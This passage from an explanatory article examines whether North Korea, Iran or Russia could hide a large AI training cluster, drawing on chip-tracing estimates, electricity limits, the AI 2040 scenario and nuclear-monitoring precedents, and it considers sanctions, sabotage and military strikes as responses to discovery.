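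An AI programme also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, because a training run can end without anyone outside the building knowing that it took place. By contrast, earthquake sensors around the world recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, though the explosion was under a kiloton, and about two weeks later a monitoring station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon gas from it.

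Nuclear powers also have a reason to reveal their weapons, because a secret bomb cannot deter an attack. A state that wants AI for hacking or analysing intelligence has no such reason. Outsiders might notice when it used an AI model, for example if its hackers suddenly became much better, but they could not easily tell where the model had come from.

### Where are the other million chips?

Governments monitor nuclear weapons partly by tracking uranium and plutonium. In 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies track foreign compute in a similar way, by combining intercepted communications, informants, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips.

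Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and the high concentration of ownership made this easier. It separately estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips too with a more thorough search, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That figure is a rough judgement rather than a count.

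The number of chips missing from the accounts gives an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is not evidence that such a cluster exists, because a cluster would reach that limit only if one owner had obtained every missing chip and put them all in one place. The missing chips more probably belong to thousands of small companies, universities and resellers.

The limit is also less firm than it looks, because Epoch AI traced chips to their owners, and an owner may not know who is using its chips. Some chips may also have moved since the records were made, as many of those smuggled into China presumably did.

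For North Korea, electricity sets a much tighter limit. The country generates an average of about 2.9 gigawatts, and a million H100s with cooling would draw 1.4 gigawatts, nearly half of that. Even 100,000 would take about 5% of the supply and cost more than $5 billion at American prices. Iran would need around 3% of its electricity for a million H100s, which would be hard to spare during its frequent power shortages. Russia would need only about 1%, so its main obstacle is getting the chips.

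### A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents

The most detailed public scenario of a covert AI project concerns China under a hypothetical agreement with the United States. In *AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the two countries agree to place their AI chips under joint monitoring and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

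In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. That is equal to about 0.5% of the roughly 100 million that developers use for AI research. The forecasters expect the project to advance slowly because they consider compute a key driver of progress, but they acknowledge it could go faster if better training methods leaked from the monitored projects.

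Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that even if China hid the other 1.5%, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, supports the plan.

These numbers come from the group's own modelling. The group's follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, says that members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". A reader's comment there quotes the group's supplement as estimating, with 80% confidence, that before the deal China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

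The group also expects better technology, including lie detectors, to expose any covert project by 2040. This is speculative. Scher points out that scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

An isolated state would be in a much weaker position than the scenario's China, which makes its own chips and can set some aside from a huge domestic stock. Half a million H100-equivalents is more than 50 times the known Indian shipment to Russia. With B200s, the site would draw about 430 megawatts including cooling, or 15% of North Korea's electricity. The leading developers in the scenario also slow down by agreement, which gives a hidden project time to close the gap. Without an agreement, a closed state would be trying to catch up with competitors that were still accelerating.

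But inspectors would not be looking for its cluster either. The scenario relies on both governments declaring their chips, admitting auditors and opening company records, and North Korea, Iran and Russia have not agreed to any of this for AI.

### Does isolation help?

Isolation prevents many ordinary leaks. In Memphis, aerial photographs revealed to the public that xAI had 35 gas turbines at Colossus when it had permission for only 15. A North Korean community could not hire an aircraft, read the permits or complain to a newspaper. North Korea also expelled the last international nuclear inspectors in April 2009, so no foreign officials are regularly there to notice anything unusual.

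Potential informants also face much greater risks. The American financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money alone would be a poor incentive for a North Korean engineer whose relatives could end up in a prison camp. Scher suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family as well, but the family would first have to leave the country.

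However, foreign governments watch these countries unusually closely. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. A state that could not protect those files might also struggle to keep an AI programme secret, though Iran had done most of the work they described years before the theft.

North Korea is also small. Commercial satellite images cost as little as $15 per square kilometre, so photographing the whole country once could cost about $1.8 million, compared with more than $250 million for Russia. The cheapest images may not be sharp enough, and analysts would still have to recognise the site, but they would have far fewer candidates to check than in Russia. North Korea has few modern industrial sites with large, steady power supplies, so a new one would attract attention.

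Russia and Iran have many more large power users. President Hassan Rouhani said in 2021 that about 85% of Iran's cryptocurrency mining was unlicensed. If the Iranian government had trouble controlling those miners even with its own electricity meters, foreign analysts would have more trouble interpreting an unexplained load using satellite data.

A state cannot stay isolated while it is buying chips, because it needs sellers, banks and shippers in other countries, where it cannot control who talks or what records survive. Foreign investigators are therefore more likely to discover a programme through its purchases than through its electricity use. However, shipping records may show which country received the servers but not which building they are in.

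The most plausible secret would be a North Korean cluster of up to a few thousand chips, which could escape satellite detection and still be far better than anything the country's scientists have described. Hiding 10,000 chips would be riskier, and 100,000 would be hard for the country to pay for, power and hide. Russia could probably hide a larger cluster, but it has less need to, since Sber and Yandex openly run AI data centres.

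### What might discovery lead to?

Tighter controls are the most likely response. The United States could sanction the suppliers, as it did with the Indian exporter within days of the news, and press other governments to close the route. New UN sanctions are less likely because Russia could veto them. Controls imposed after delivery would make it harder to repair the cluster or buy the next generation of chips, but they would not remove the chips already delivered.

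A foreign government might also try sabotage, which could do more lasting damage to a cluster than to an enrichment plant. Iran's own workshops could replace the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet, but a closed state would have to smuggle in new chips.

Military attacks on secret programmes also have precedents. Besides the Syrian reactor, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and attacks in 2026 damaged Iran's national AI platform. A data centre is an easier target than a tunnel under a mountain because it depends on exposed power and cooling equipment. But an attack cannot erase a finished model if a copy is stored elsewhere, whereas uranium or plutonium is much harder to protect this way.

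An attacker would also have to be sure of the target. In the late 1990s the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors gained access in 1999, after negotiations that involved food aid, and found empty tunnels. A suspected AI site would be even harder to judge from outside, because weather forecasters and banks use similar buildings.

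Experts disagree about whether the threat of sabotage or attack would stop a state from starting a programme. Supporters of deterrence argue that a government will not spend billions on a cluster that its enemies can destroy in one night. Iran's history gives this argument some support. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003 mainly because of international pressure, which had grown after the exposure of Natanz.

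Iraq's history is the strongest evidence on the other side. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack on Osirak led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with much stronger political support than before. If she is right, the attack removed one route to a bomb but made the government more determined to find another. A government whose first AI cluster was bombed might likewise decide to build a better-hidden one, though replacing the chips would be harder than hiring physicists was for Iraq.

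Threats also have to be believable. In 1994 the United States considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so an attack would be even more dangerous, and few governments would take that risk over a language model weaker than ones anybody could download. They might attack over a model they thought could cause mass casualties, but only if they recognised the danger before training finished. A large training run may last only a few months. By comparison, Western governments did not expose Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009, though construction had begun by 2007 at the latest.
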